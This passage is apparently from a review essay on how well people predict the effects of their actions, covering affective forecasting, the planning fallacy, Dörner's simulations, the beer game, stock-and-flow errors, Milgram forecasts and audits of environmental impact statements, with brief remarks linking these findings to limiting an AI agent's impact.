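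There is better evidence on how well people predict the strength of a feeling than on how well they predict its duration. Most studies measure how strongly people feel at one later moment, and only a handful have tracked how quickly a feeling fades. Someone who overestimates how sad they will be a month after a breakup may have misjudged how bad it would be at first, how fast they would recover, or both.

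One proposed cause is focalism, which means concentrating on one event and forgetting what else will be going on. Wilson and colleagues found that college football fans overestimated how much a win or loss would affect their happiness, partly because they overestimated how often they would think about the game. The error shrank, but did not disappear, when fans first considered what else they would be doing in the days afterwards. People also underestimate how quickly they will adapt. They may not learn from their mistakes, because they tend to misremember their predictions as closer to what they later felt.

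### The dispute over how researchers ask

Levine and colleagues argued that researchers' questions had created part of the bias. In a typical study, people imagine that their candidate has won an election and then predict how happy they will feel "in general". They may take this to mean how happy they will feel about the result. Weeks later, researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, and people report their overall mood. Part of the gap between the two answers may therefore come from people interpreting the question differently each time.

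People's everyday moods can differ greatly from how they feel when asked about a particular event. In a study of people who kept electronic diaries, everyday moods were about the same a few months before and a few months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the same people felt intensely anxious, sad and angry when researchers asked them about the attacks.

Three weeks before the 2008 US presidential election, Levine and colleagues asked students to predict, on a scale from 1 to 9, how happy they would feel just after a victory for Barack Obama. Half predicted their feelings in general, and half predicted their feelings about the result. With either wording, Obama's supporters predicted about 7.5 and John McCain's supporters about 3.

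How accurately students had predicted their feelings after the election depended heavily on the wording of the question. When it was about feelings in general, both groups had predicted more extreme feelings than they reported, with a *g* of 0.48 for Obama's supporters and 1.44 for McCain's. When it was about the result, McCain's supporters had been accurate and Obama's were slightly happier than they had expected. The correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.89 for feelings about the result and 0.30 for feelings in general. The higher figure somewhat overstates people's foresight because it combines two opposing camps, and anyone who knew which candidate a student supported could have predicted most of the difference between the camps' feelings.

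In a follow-up, at least three quarters of the students who answered the general question said they had taken it to be about the election result. In another study, on exam grades, students made more moderate predictions when two extra questions made the meaning clearer. Their predicted happiness after a better grade than expected fell from 8.4 to 7.4.

The exam study also shows that predicting feelings is only part of foresight, because a student who knows exactly how a bad grade will feel may still not expect to get one. Sixty percent of the students expected a grade in the A range, and 18% got one.

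Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, replied that Levine's team had left out studies that contradicted its claim, misclassified others, combined conditions meant to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. The table shows how far apart the two sides' values of *g* were, with positive values indicating overestimates.

| What researchers asked people to report | Average error in the 2012 meta-analysis | Wilson and Gilbert's recalculation |
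|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general, after a delay | 0.80 | Not in dispute |
| Feelings in general, immediately after the event | 0.16 | No single figure |
| Feelings about the event, after a delay | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Feelings about the event, immediately afterwards | −0.01 | 0.50, or 0.35 without the disputed studies |

The argument was partly about what counts as a delay. In *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive*, Levine, Lench and colleagues (2013) tested the effect of short delays using a newspaper article about a child's death. People who had read only a summary predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, and their average prediction was 4.92 out of 9. People who read the full article and rated their feelings immediately averaged 4.33. Between reading and rating, some people answered two dull questions about the writing, and they averaged 3.41. Others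 watched a neutral two-minute video and averaged 2.93.

Feelings can therefore fade within minutes once people think about something else, which supports counting short gaps as delays. But the immediate ratings were still 0.59 points below the prediction. This difference was not statistically significant, though it does not rule out a modest bias even at the moment of reading.

Both sides accept that people overestimate how much an event will change their overall mood. They disagree about whether people also overestimate their feelings about the event itself, and the two relevant groups have only seven studies each, too few to settle the disagreement. If people overestimate only because they misunderstand the researchers' question, they may do better when they choose a job for themselves, but if they really expect one event to dominate their lives, they will make the same mistake in that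 choice.

### Getting the size wrong and the order right

Suppose three people predict happiness of 2, 3 and 4 after failing a test, and then feel 4, 5 and 6. Each prediction is two points too low, but the predictions rank the three people correctly. Michael Tyler Mathieu and Samuel Gosling looked for this kind of accuracy in the raw data of 16 studies with 1,074 participants. *Are We Bad at Forecasting Our Emotions?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that people did better by this measure than their average error suggests. Gosling gives the example of an HIV clinic, which could use clients' predictions to decide who most needs a counsellor, even if most clients will be less upset than they expect.

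The predictions were still far from reliable at ranking who would feel worse. The average correlation between predicted and actual feelings was 0.28. If both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of people, the one who predicted feeling worse will actually feel worse about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

Choosing an action requires a different ordering, in which one person ranks several possible events. This can be very easy. Gilbert said in *Pleasure by Proxy* (Harvard Magazine, 2010) that everyone prefers a weekend in Paris to a blow on the head with a plank. It is harder when the options are similar, such as two decent jobs. Even a correct order isn't enough for someone who has to decide whether a benefit outweighs the drawbacks, because that depends on how large the benefit is.

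### Borrowing someone else's experience

People can also predict how they will feel about an event by asking someone who has been through it instead of imagining it, which Gilbert calls surrogation. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert and colleagues, 2009) compared the two methods using five-minute speed dates. As *Time* describes the design, some women saw the man's photograph and a profile with details such as his height, home town and favourite film. Others saw only another woman's rating, from 1 to 100, of how much she had enjoyed her date with him. Each woman predicted her own enjoyment and then went on the date.

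The women who saw only the other woman's rating made more accurate predictions. The same thing happened in a second experiment, in which 88 students predicted how they would react to an evaluation by their peers. Harvard Magazine reports an improvement of 30 to 60 percent, though the speed-date result comes from only 25 predictions, so its exact size is uncertain. Participants and independent judges had expected information about the event to be more useful than a stranger's reaction to it.

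*Predicting what we will like*, a later paper on the same method, concludes that asking a stranger can be as good as asking a friend.

A simple model shows when copying another person's rating of an event should predict enjoyment better than imagining the event. Suppose people's enjoyment varies around a common average with standard deviation σ. Copying one randomly chosen person's rating then gives a typical error of √2 × σ, while imagining the event gives a typical error of √(b² + s²), where b is the bias of the person's imagination and s is its random scatter.

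If b is 15 and s is 10 on a 100-point scale, imagining gives a typical error of 18 points. If σ is 10, copying one stranger gives an error of 14 points, and copying the average of ten strangers gives 10.5. But if σ is 20, copying one stranger gives an error of 28 points, and imagining is better. Gilbert acknowledges that surrogation is a poor strategy for questions on which people's reactions vary widely, such as their favourite number.

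### When nobody has done it before

Surrogation relies on a report from someone who has already taken the action. No such report exists for a first-ever action, so people must imagine the outcome, which was the less accurate method in both experiments. Reports on similar actions are the closest substitute, but choosing them requires judging which similarities matter. People could also get a report by trying the action on a small scale, but then they would not be predicting its impact without a trial.

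The lack of a report from someone who has already had the experience matters more for predicting harm than for predicting how much one will enjoy a speed date. With a report, people can correct a prediction without understanding why it was wrong. A woman who reads that another woman rated her enjoyment of the date 40 out of 100 doesn't need to know what was wrong with it. The person who goes first has to think of the problem unaided, and imagined scenes tend to leave out the unfamiliar and peripheral details that may be causing it.

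The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that nobody can know in advance what certain experiences, such as becoming a parent, will be like, because they change the person who has them. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* (2022) criticises this view using a meta-analysis that compares forecasts of such experiences with forecasts of ordinary ones. But expectant parents have usually heard a great deal from other parents, so even accurate forecasts from them would be weak evidence about actions that nobody has taken.

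### Underestimating how long things take

People also tend to underestimate how long their own work will take, even when they know similar work has taken longer. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked university students when they would finish their final-year theses.

| Prediction or result | Average number of days |
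|---|---|
| If everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| If everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

Only about 30% of the students finished by the date they had predicted. On average, the theses took 64% longer than the students' realistic predictions and a week longer than their worst-case predictions. Asking the students to imagine things going badly therefore lengthened their predictions, but not by enough.

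In another experiment, people thought aloud while making their predictions. They mostly described how they planned to do the work and seldom mentioned how long earlier tasks had taken. When they explained why they had been late before, they tended to blame temporary causes specific to that occasion, such as a broken computer, which gave them no reason to expect a delay this time.

Each step added to a plan is another thing that can go wrong, but Osman predicts that the more fully people spell out the steps to a goal, the more confident they will be of reaching it.

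Buehler and colleagues removed the bias toward underestimating completion times by having people recall how long earlier tasks had taken and then work out a plausible way for the new task to take as long. Recalling the earlier times was not enough on its own. Observers who predicted someone else's completion time made more use of that person's past record, but they overestimated how long the work would take.

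Kahneman and Tversky recommended that forecasters choose a group of similar past projects, find out how long they took, and only then adjust for what is special about the new one. For example, if earlier theses took on average 64% longer than their authors predicted, a student who expects to need 30 days should plan for about 49. A student who must not be late also needs to know how much the overruns varied, and should choose a date that, say, nine out of ten earlier students would have met.

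Kahneman had himself underestimated how long a project would take. He was on a team writing a school textbook on decision-making, and its members estimated that they would need about two more years. He then asked a colleague, a curriculum expert who had given a similar estimate, how long other such teams had taken. The colleague knew of such teams but hadn't thought to use that knowledge in his estimate. He realised that about 40% had never finished and the rest had all taken at least seven years. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later.

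Forecasters can use past records to correct an estimate without knowing what will cause the delay, so the textbook team did not have to foresee its particular setbacks. But this works only if there are comparable cases, and the choice of cases can determine the forecast. The first nuclear reactor, for instance, could have been classed as a construction project, a physics experiment or a new kind of power source, each with a different record. Records of how long projects took are also of little use for predicting side effects that nobody measured.

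People can prepare for errors in their forecasts even when they can't correct them. Bulley and Irish point out that people know their picture of the future may be wrong, so they buy insurance, keep receipts and back up their files. A student can also leave a few spare weeks before a deadline. These precautions work even if people don't correctly predict what will go wrong, as long as money, a spare copy or extra time can repair the damage.

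## Experiments on changing complex systems and predicting other people

Spare time can protect a student whose plan goes wrong, but it is much less help to someone running a town, where harm can build up for years before anybody notices. In the lecture *Denken und Handeln in Unbestimmtheit und Komplexität*, the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner (1983) pointed out that other animals learn whether an action works only afterwards, whereas people can first try it in an inner model of the world. He asked whether this ability was good enough for the complicated, fast-changing world that people had used it to build. Politicians and managers did not much like psychologists watching them, so Dörner and his colleagues built computer simulations of places and let volunteers run them.

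### Running a simulated country and town

In Tanaland, an imaginary region of Africa, each player had dictatorial powers and the goal of improving the inhabitants' well-being. Players could irrigate fields, build dams and roads, or improve medical care. They had six planning sessions over ten simulated years, and at each one they could see how their policies were working and change them.

According to *The Logic of Failure* (2011), a summary of Dörner's book of the same name, the first three sessions went well. Players brought in fertiliser and doctors, families had more children, and people lived longer. Then, typically in month 88, famine broke out. The farming population fell below its starting level and the herds died. Most players ended with a wasteland, but one finished with a stable population and a much better quality of life.

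The failures came from side effects of measures that had helped at first. Larger herds stripped the soil, irrigation drained a limited supply of groundwater, and a healthier population outgrew its food supply. Players could have found out about these limits by asking, but most didn't ask.

*Sim City* (2022), a blog post on leadership, quotes Dörner's explanation that one famine happened because the food supply grew linearly while the population grew exponentially. Suppose a region has 1,000 people and enough food for 1,600. The population grows by 20% a year, and each year the farms can feed 200 more people.

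| Year | People | People the food can support | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 600 |
| 1 | 1,200 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 2 | 1,440 | 2,000 | 560 |
| 4 | 2,074 | 2,400 | 326 |
| 5 | 2,488 | 2,600 | 112 |
| 6 | 2,986 | 2,800 | −186 |

In the first year, the population and the food supply both grow by 200. Anyone who extends those trends in a straight line will expect the spare capacity to stay at 600, but it is gone by year 6. People often extrapolate like this. *Understanding Dynamic Systems and Non-linearity* (Fischer, 2015) cites experiments in which people underestimated exponential growth by as much as 90%. They made this mistake whether they saw numbers, saw graphs, or watched the growth directly.

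Trying an action gives little protection against harm that appears years later. Tanaland's players could watch the effects of their policies instead of relying on foresight alone, but the early results were good, and by the time the bad ones appeared, the population was already too large to feed.

Dörner's larger simulation, Lohhausen, used more than 2,000 variables to model a small German town and the watch factory it owned. Forty-eight people each governed the town for ten simulated years, over eight two-hour sessions. Dörner compared the most successful participants with the least successful.

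The successful mayors worked out what a vague goal such as "better" meant, then kept to fairly steady priorities. The unsuccessful ones attended to whatever problem was most noticeable and dropped it when another appeared. They jumped between topics or got absorbed in details. Successful mayors also made more decisions and backed up each main measure with several supporting ones. As the sessions went on, they asked fewer but more detailed questions than the others, and they stopped more often to think about their own strategy.

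Some unsuccessful players became aggressive or tried to escape the problem. When a factory's output fell, for example, some threatened to execute workers for "sabotage", and others began to miss appointments with the researchers. Dörner reported that neither intelligence nor education explained who did well, and that scientists did no better than people from the humanities.

These comparisons exaggerate the differences between typical players because they leave out everyone in the middle. They also don't show that good habits caused the good results. A mayor whose town is failing has more emergencies to jump between, so the failure may have caused some of the jumping.

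### The beer game

Most people also do badly at managing a much simpler system. In the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students, four players run a supply chain. A retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Beer arrives several weeks after a player orders it, or later if the supplier has run out. Each case in storage costs $0.50 a week, and each case that a player owes but can't deliver costs $1. Players can't discuss their plans, and only the retailer sees what customers order.

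In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, Sterman (1987) analysed 11 games with 44 players, who ranged from undergraduates to senior executives. The only change was that customer orders rose from four cases a week to eight in week 5 and stayed there.

On average, teams' costs were ten times the lowest that a simple ordering rule could achieve with the same information. When demand rose, stocks ran out and players ordered more and more. When all that beer arrived, they almost stopped ordering. The swings in orders grew along the supply chain, and orders at the factory peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, although customers never wanted more than eight.

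Sterman found that a rule with four adjustable numbers described most players' orders well:

order = L + α(S′ − S − βP)

Here L is the demand the player expects, S is the stock on hand minus any unfilled orders, and P is the pipeline, meaning beer the player has ordered but not yet received. S′ is the player's target, α is the fraction of the shortfall the player orders each week, and β is the fraction of the pipeline the player takes into account. The fourth adjustable number determines how quickly L follows recent demand. If the formula gives a negative number, the player orders nothing.

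The average β was 0.34, so players typically took account of only about a third of the beer already on its way. Only five of the 44 took account of more than two thirds.

Suppose a player is 10 cases short, orders the whole apparent shortfall each week, and has to wait three weeks for the first delivery. If she counts all the cases already on order, she orders 10 extra cases once. If she counts 34% of them, she orders 10 in the first week, 6.6 in the second and 4.4 in the third, or 21 in total. If she counts none of them, she orders 30. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes because the first one hasn't arrived.

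The benchmark used the same kind of rule, with α and β both set to 1. So to cut costs greatly, players needed to remember the orders they had already placed, but they did not need to understand the whole chain in detail.

The players' own orders had caused the swings, but most players blamed outside events. Better information about customers would not have been enough to prevent the swings. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect and the Observed Value of Inventory Information*, told every player how likely each level of demand was and removed the usual operational causes of swings in orders, but the swings still grew along the supply chain.

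### Filling a bathtub

The beer game combines delays with accumulation, the build-up of a quantity when more flows in than out. Many people find accumulation hard even without a delay. Suppose a bathtub contains 50 litres of water and loses 5 litres a minute through the drain. The tap runs at 10 litres a minute, and someone turns it down steadily to 6 over eight minutes, then leaves it there.

| Minute | Inflow (litres a minute) | Outflow (litres a minute) | Net flow (litres a minute) | Water in the tub (litres) |
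|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | +5 | 50 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 | +3 | 66 |
| 8 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 74 |
| 12 | 6 | 5 | +1 | 78 |

The inflow has fallen by 40%, but the water keeps rising because more still comes in than goes out. If the tub holds 80 litres, it will overflow at minute 14, six minutes after the person finished turning down the tap. The level will stop rising only if the inflow falls to 5 litres a minute, and drop only if it falls below that. The amount of water at time T is the starting amount plus the integral of inflow minus outflow from 0 to T.

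In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave business students at MIT graphs of the water flowing into and out of a tub and asked them to draw the amount of water in the tub over time. Fewer than half drew it correctly. This result challenges the usual explanation for failures in simulations like Tanaland, that people understand the individual parts of a system but can't cope with so many at once.

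Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don't well-educated adults understand accumulation*, tested 173 graduate students, all of whom had studied calculus. The students saw a graph of how many people entered and left a department store each minute for half an hour. Nearly all could read the graph; 96% identified the minute when the most people entered, and 95% the minute when the most left. But only 44% could tell when the store was fullest, and 31% when it was emptiest.

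The store was fullest in minute 13, when the two lines crossed, because until then more people had been entering than leaving. The most common mistake, which 29% of the students made, was to choose minute 8, when arrivals exceeded departures by the most. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic, the assumption that a quantity will rise and fall in the same pattern as the flows that change it.

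The same mistake affects judgments about climate policy. When Cronin and colleagues were writing, people were emitting greenhouse gases about twice as fast as natural processes removed them. If removal stayed the same, a 30% cut in emissions would slow the rise in the atmospheric concentration of these gases but not stop it, just as turning down the tap did not stop the tub from filling. In experiments, the vast majority of adults have expected the concentration to follow the same pattern as emissions. Someone who makes this mistake can correctly predict how much a policy will cut emissions and still be wrong about whether it will stop the gases from building up.

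### How much depends on the question

Fischer argues that earlier researchers' questions made people look worse at reasoning about inflows and outflows than they are. The original graph problem showed past inflow as a line and outflow as a single dot, which puzzled many participants. In an experiment with 170 people, 16% solved the original version. When the researchers drew both flows as lines and gave the starting amount, up to 40% did. In a version using words and numbers, giving the starting amount raised the success rate from 40% to 80%.

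Nobody needs the starting amount to tell whether something is rising or falling. Since knowing the starting amount still helped so much, many people had probably been trying to calculate an answer instead of comparing the inflow with the outflow.

Another experiment, with 107 people, used plain verbal questions without graphs, and most participants answered correctly. Some people who knew that inflow must equal outflow for a quantity to stay constant still drew the two flows as parallel lines with a gap between them, which would mean the flows were unequal. They understood more than their drawings suggested, like the students who could catch a swinging ball but couldn't draw its path.

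The wording and layout therefore cause part of the failure, perhaps much of it, but not all of it, because most people still failed the improved graph problem. People also still copied the shape of one line onto another when the researchers removed a feature of the display that might have encouraged it.

What people pay attention to may explain some of the remaining errors. In a third experiment, with 148 people, those who tended to notice a figure's overall shape did better on the department store problem than those who focused on the figure's parts. An exercise in looking at whole pictures also improved people's answers. So at least some people who fail can reason correctly about accumulation but don't think to compare the flows. Outside the laboratory, there may be nobody to prompt them.

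### Predicting what other people will do

A beer-game player has to predict the other players' orders as well as the movement of beer. Many real actions also affect the world mostly through how other people respond, and those people may be facing a situation in which nobody has observed them before.

The psychologist Stanley Milgram collected forecasts of such responses for his obedience experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told each participant to give another man an electric shock for every wrong answer in a memory test. The shocks went up in 30 steps from 15 to 450 volts. The man was working with Milgram and received no shocks, but he pretended to be in pain.

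Milgram described the experiment in detail to 14 psychology students and asked how many participants would go to 450 volts. Their forecasts ranged from 0 to 3% and averaged 1.2%. In the experiment, 26 of 40 participants (65%) continued to 450 volts. He also asked 40 psychiatrists about a version in which the victim demands to be let out at 150 volts. They expected most participants to stop at that point and only about one in a thousand to reach the end, but 25 of 40 did.

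The students' forecasts were all far too low, so averaging them could not remove the bias. One common explanation is that forecasters thought about what sort of person would torture a stranger and gave too little weight to the experimenter's insistence and how small each step was.

Some critics doubt that all the participants believed the shocks were real. If many didn't, the experiments are weaker evidence about obedience, but the forecasts of what participants would do were still wrong.

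The result of one version would not have made the others easy to predict. When participants had to force the victim's hand onto a metal plate, 30% obeyed to the end. When the experimenter left the room and gave his orders by telephone, only about 20% obeyed to the end.

In a more recent study, *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (2019), Roseanna Sommers and Vanessa Bohns asked laboratory participants to unlock their phones and hand them over to be searched in another room. Of 103 people, 100 agreed. A separate group only imagined being asked. Most of them thought a reasonable person would refuse, and they overestimated how free they would feel to say no.

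Sommers and Bohns then tested an obvious remedy, telling people explicitly that they could refuse, but it did not significantly reduce the number who agreed. A policymaker who only imagined how people would respond could therefore have misjudged both the problem and the remedy.

People can also overestimate how well others will behave when nobody is giving orders, though sometimes by less. In *Feeling "Holier Than Thou"*, Nicholas Epley and David Dunning (2000) asked students about an upcoming charity daffodil sale. The students predicted that 56% of their peers would buy at least one flower, and 43% did. They were much less accurate about themselves, as 83% had expected to buy one. Epley and Dunning argued that people use their general knowledge of human behaviour to predict others but set it aside when predicting their own actions.

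Milgram's experiments became famous partly because their results were surprising, so they probably understate how well people usually predict others. Experts' forecasts for whole sets of policy and behavioural trials are a fairer test of average accuracy. But the surprising cases matter most for an agent that has to avoid harm. Someone who trusted the psychiatrists' predictions would have expected the victim's protests to prevent nearly all the worst outcomes.

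### From the laboratory to a real or changed system

Dörner's team designed Tanaland so that most players would fail, so the failure rate doesn't show how often real development projects fail. Real officials have advisers and local knowledge, and they can try a policy in one village first. Real firms can talk to their suppliers. But players in a simulation see ten years of results in a few sessions, while a real official may have moved to another job before the harm appears.

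The simulations are better evidence about the kinds of mistake people make. Researchers know exactly how the system works, so they can tell whether a player's own actions caused a crisis. Some of the same mistakes occur outside the laboratory. Sterman argues that real production and distribution systems have the same kinds of swings as the beer game. His everyday example is overcooking a meal on an electric hob that stays hot after the cook turns it off.

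The evidence is mixed on whether practice helps. Booth Sweeney and Sterman describe earlier studies of complicated simulations in which people learned little, and slowly, even with unlimited time, repeated attempts and rewards for doing well. But Fu and Gonzalez found that people improved significantly at the beer game through practice.

Experience may help with unfamiliar systems too. *The Logic of Failure* describes a comparison in which 15 senior managers did significantly better than 15 students on every measure and adapted their approach to several different problems. Dörner's team could not tell whether the managers did better because of their experience or because talented people become senior managers. People who were taught about complex systems felt that the lessons had helped and could discuss their failures in better terminology, but they performed no better than people who had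 received no instruction.

People who improve their score on one simulation may not be able to manage a different one. In experiments that Fischer reviews, people practised predicting one quantity from another, then made predictions beyond the range they had practised on. Most seemed to recall the nearest examples and extend a straight line through them, which works only if the relationship is roughly linear. Fischer argues that people learn something about the shape of an exponential curve, though not accurately. She also argues that learning a rule is not always better than recalling examples. When growth is levelling off, people who try to fit a rule to everything they have seen may predict less accurately than those who extend a line.

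Two beer-game players could improve equally for different reasons. One might remember that customers eventually order eight cases a week, which is useful only if demand is the same next time. The other might learn to count the beer that has been ordered but not yet delivered. If a firm needs 1,000 items a week and each order takes six weeks to arrive, it should have 6,000 on order. If the delay doubles, the second player can work out that the firm now needs 12,000 on order, while the first has learned nothing that would help. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to change the delay and see who adjusts before running out of stock.

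## Field records of predictions compared with results

People sometimes write down what they expect an action to do, and someone later measures what it did. The largest records of this kind come from environmental impact statements, forecasts of randomised trials, and companies' tests of changes to their websites. These records are closer to the safety problem than predictions about falling blocks, because they cover real actions that somebody wanted to take. But most were not designed as fair tests of foresight, and each leaves out cases in a way that can make people look better or worse at predicting than they are.

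### Audits of environmental impact statements

Since 1970, American federal agencies have had to predict the environmental effects of a major project before starting it, and compare them with the effects of alternatives, including doing nothing. A limit on an AI agent's impact would require much the same comparison before each action. Agencies wrote 10,475 environmental impact statements in the first decade, and few people went back to check the predictions.

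Paul Culhane's audit of American environmental impact statements appeared in Environment Canada's *Audit and Evaluation in Environmental Assessment and Management* (1987). His team read 29 statements for projects such as dams, highways, nuclear plants and housing developments, and counted 1,105 forecasts. Fewer than a quarter contained any numbers. Only one gave a numerical probability, so nobody could measure how well calibrated the forecasters were. The team used agency records, site documents and 120 interviews to compare 239 impacts with what the statements had led readers to expect.

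| What the team found | Impacts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Close to the forecast, or complicated but arguably accurate | 69 | 29% |
| Within the range of a vague forecast | 64 | 27% |
| No effect forecast and none visible, accuracy obvious, or too early to tell | 21 | 9% |
| Smaller than forecast | 25 | 10% |
| Larger than forecast | 10 | 4% |
| Some effect forecast, but none clearly visible | 18 | 8% |
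| Inconsistent with the forecast | 15 | 6% |
| Not forecast, or badly understated | 8 | 3% |
| Disputed, spurious or otherwise inaccurate | 9 | 4% |

Culhane deliberately used a double negative to sum up the forecasts, calling them "not inaccurate." Fewer than a third were clearly right, though few were clearly wrong. Many of the rest were so vague that almost no result could have contradicted them. For example, officials forecast that the school system had enough capacity for any extra pupils from a housing development in St Paul, Minnesota. Enrolment at the local school had already fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have held even if enrolment had doubled.

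Some of the predictions that clearly failed were stated very confidently. Planners of a Virginia suburb next to a police firing range wrote that "there is no possibility that projectiles would overshoot the range." In April 1983, visiting military police hit houses and yards there with a few dozen stray bullets.

A later British audit found a higher rate of accuracy. Wood, Dipper and Jones (2000), in *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects*, examined 865 predictions from 28 projects. They could check 488 of them, and judged 79% of those accurate or nearly accurate. They could not check the other 377, mostly because data were missing, the wording was vague, or the timing made a check impossible. The share of all 865 predictions that were accurate or nearly accurate could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 88%, depending on how many of the unchecked ones were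 right.

Ralf Buckley's 1991 audit of Australian statements was stricter. He included only quantified predictions that he could test against monitoring data, and scored each by how close the predicted size was to the actual one, so a prediction of 10 units scores 50% if the result is either 5 or 20. The average score was 44%. Canadian Consulting Engineer's *Who's assessing the assessments* cites this result and a complaint by Joanne Treweek, another specialist, that the lack of monitoring "effectively renders ecological impact assessment useless" for regulation. The Australian 44% measures how close the predicted sizes were, while the British 79% is the share of predictions an auditor was willing to accept, so the two figures don't contradict each other.

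Buckley also found that predictions were less accurate where the impact turned out worse than expected, which is more worrying for the safety argument. These predictions averaged 33% accuracy, compared with 53% where the impact was as severe as predicted or milder. A score of 33% for an underestimate means the harm was about three times the predicted size.

In the American audit, by contrast, 25 effects were smaller than forecast and 10 were larger. Many of the effects were benefits, so the overestimates don't show that the forecasters were cautious. The US Army Corps of Engineers, for example, justified deepening a harbour channel near Boston by saying that deeper tankers would use it. The new channel could take them, as the Corps had predicted, but their main customer, a power station, closed just as the work finished, and the number of deep ships fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between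 15 and 25.

*Years late and millions short* (Collard, Dempsey and colleagues, 2023) audited the economic benefits predicted for coal mines in British Columbia. As its title indicates, the benefits came later and were smaller than predicted. This resembles the planning fallacy, although a company seeking permission for a mine also has a reason to be optimistic.

### Predicting that a safeguard will work

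Harm from a project often depends on protective measures, so forecasters have to predict both the damage the project would do without them and how much of that damage they would prevent. Hard-rock mines are a useful case because their impact statements often separate the two predictions. *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hardrock Mines* (Kuipers, Maest and colleagues, 2006) recorded forecasts of water quality with and without protective measures.

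Maest and Kuipers studied 25 American mines in depth for *Comparison of Predicted and Actual Water Quality at Hard Rock Mines*. They found that mining later pushed contaminants in surface water or groundwater above the permitted level at 19 of them (76%). Forecasters had overestimated the benefit of protective measures at most of the mines, and the measures failed at 16. Errors in describing the rock or the flow of water also caused problems. Mines close to water, with rock likely to release acid or other contaminants, exceeded the limits more often, so these basic warning signs were useful for prediction. The campaign group Earthworks supported the work, and the researchers chose mines partly because their records were accessible. The 25 mines were similar to the larger group of 71 whose environmental impact statements the researchers reviewed, but 76% is not a reliable failure rate for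 mines in general.

Culhane had found that agencies mostly kept their promises about protective measures, and these promises were among the most accurate forecasts in his audit. The findings are compatible because it is much easier to predict one's own actions than their effects. A company, for example, can build the water treatment plant it promised and still pollute the river.

In *Ecological impact assessments fail to reduce risk of bat casualties*, Lintott, Richardson and colleagues compared the risk to bats that assessors had expected at 29 British wind farms with estimates of how many bats the turbines killed. The rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 would mean the assessors had ranked the sites perfectly. So the assessors had some idea which sites were dangerous, though the correlation was only just statistically significant. The team concluded that the protective measures based on these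 assessments had been ineffective.

One possible reason is that turbines attract bats. If so, a survey before construction shows how many bats use the site without turbines, but not how many would come once the turbines were there. More surveys of the empty site would not reveal that number, because it depends on building the turbines. Even without knowing which sites are worst, operators can reduce deaths by limiting turbine rotation on summer and early autumn nights, when bats are most active.

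Forecasters can do much better when they understand the process and have measured what goes into it. *Evaluation of Process Oriented Water Quality Predictions for Pit Lakes* compared predictions for two flooded mine pits in central Germany with eight to ten years of monitoring. For six dissolved substances that hardly react, measured values differed from predictions by 9% on average at one stage of the comparison. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, and substances that do react are harder to predict. Still, this is far better than the typical Australian result, and the forecasters didn't have to predict what people or animals would do.

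### What the audits leave out

A forecast of harm can turn out wrong because it led someone to prevent the harm. If officials warn that a factory will poison a stream and the owner then installs an effective filter, the stream stays clean and the warning looks like a false alarm.

Suppose 20 of 100 projects would cause pollution if nobody intervened, and forecasters warn about 16 of those 20 and none of the others. Their risk recall is 80%, and every warning is correct. Builders then install filters that prevent the pollution at 12 of the 16. An auditor who looks only at the results sees eight polluted sites, four of which had warnings, and 12 sites that had warnings but no pollution. The apparent risk recall is 50%, and only a quarter of the warnings seem correct. To score the forecasters fairly, the auditor would need to know what would have happened without the filters.

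Forecasts can also come true because someone controls the outcome. When the Corps blasted rock near petroleum tanks in the same harbour outside Boston, it promised to keep vibration at the nearest building to 0.5 inches per second. A contractor measured every blast, and the readings were nearly always less than half the limit. A small child jumping on a carpeted floor in the same house produced 0.52. Culhane's team correctly counted this as an accurate forecast, but the Corps could adjust its blasting as it went and did not have to predict the vibration correctly in advance.

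Wood and colleagues audited only projects that had received planning permission, so the worst projects may be missing. If officials refused other projects because they correctly foresaw severe harm, the audit left out those correct predictions. It also left out any harmless projects that officials refused by mistake.

The American and British audits found very few impacts that nobody had predicted. Culhane's team found three, two of them minor and beneficial, plus five that the statements had badly understated. Wood and colleagues found six. *Dealing with uncertainty in impact assessment*, from EIANZ, the professional institute for environmental practitioners in Australia and New Zealand, also states that assessors rarely miss an impact entirely but often get its size wrong.

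This is encouraging, but auditors generally begin with a list of predictions and look for data on each. They will find an effect that isn't on the list only if someone else has noticed it. Culhane's team had numerical data on only nine biological impacts, so they could easily have missed an unexpected decline in an insect or a fish. *The Role of Monitoring and Auditing in Environmental Impact Assessment (EIA) Process* (Ahammed, 2007) describes monitoring and auditing as among the weakest parts of the process worldwide. *From Prediction to Performance*, a call for contributions to the International Association for Impact Assessment's 2027 conference, still asks for studies that compare outcomes with predictions, so monitoring and auditing may not have improved enough since.

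In one of Culhane's cases of understated harm, the Environmental Protection Agency predicted the harm in comments on the draft, but the Corps flatly denied that it would happen. An organisation's written predictions can therefore miss a harm that someone involved foresaw.

### Experts' forecasts of randomised trials

Randomised trials remove several of these difficulties. Researchers randomly assign people to an intervention or a comparison group, so the difference between the groups estimates what the intervention caused. If forecasters give numbers beforehand, researchers don't have to interpret vague predictions later.

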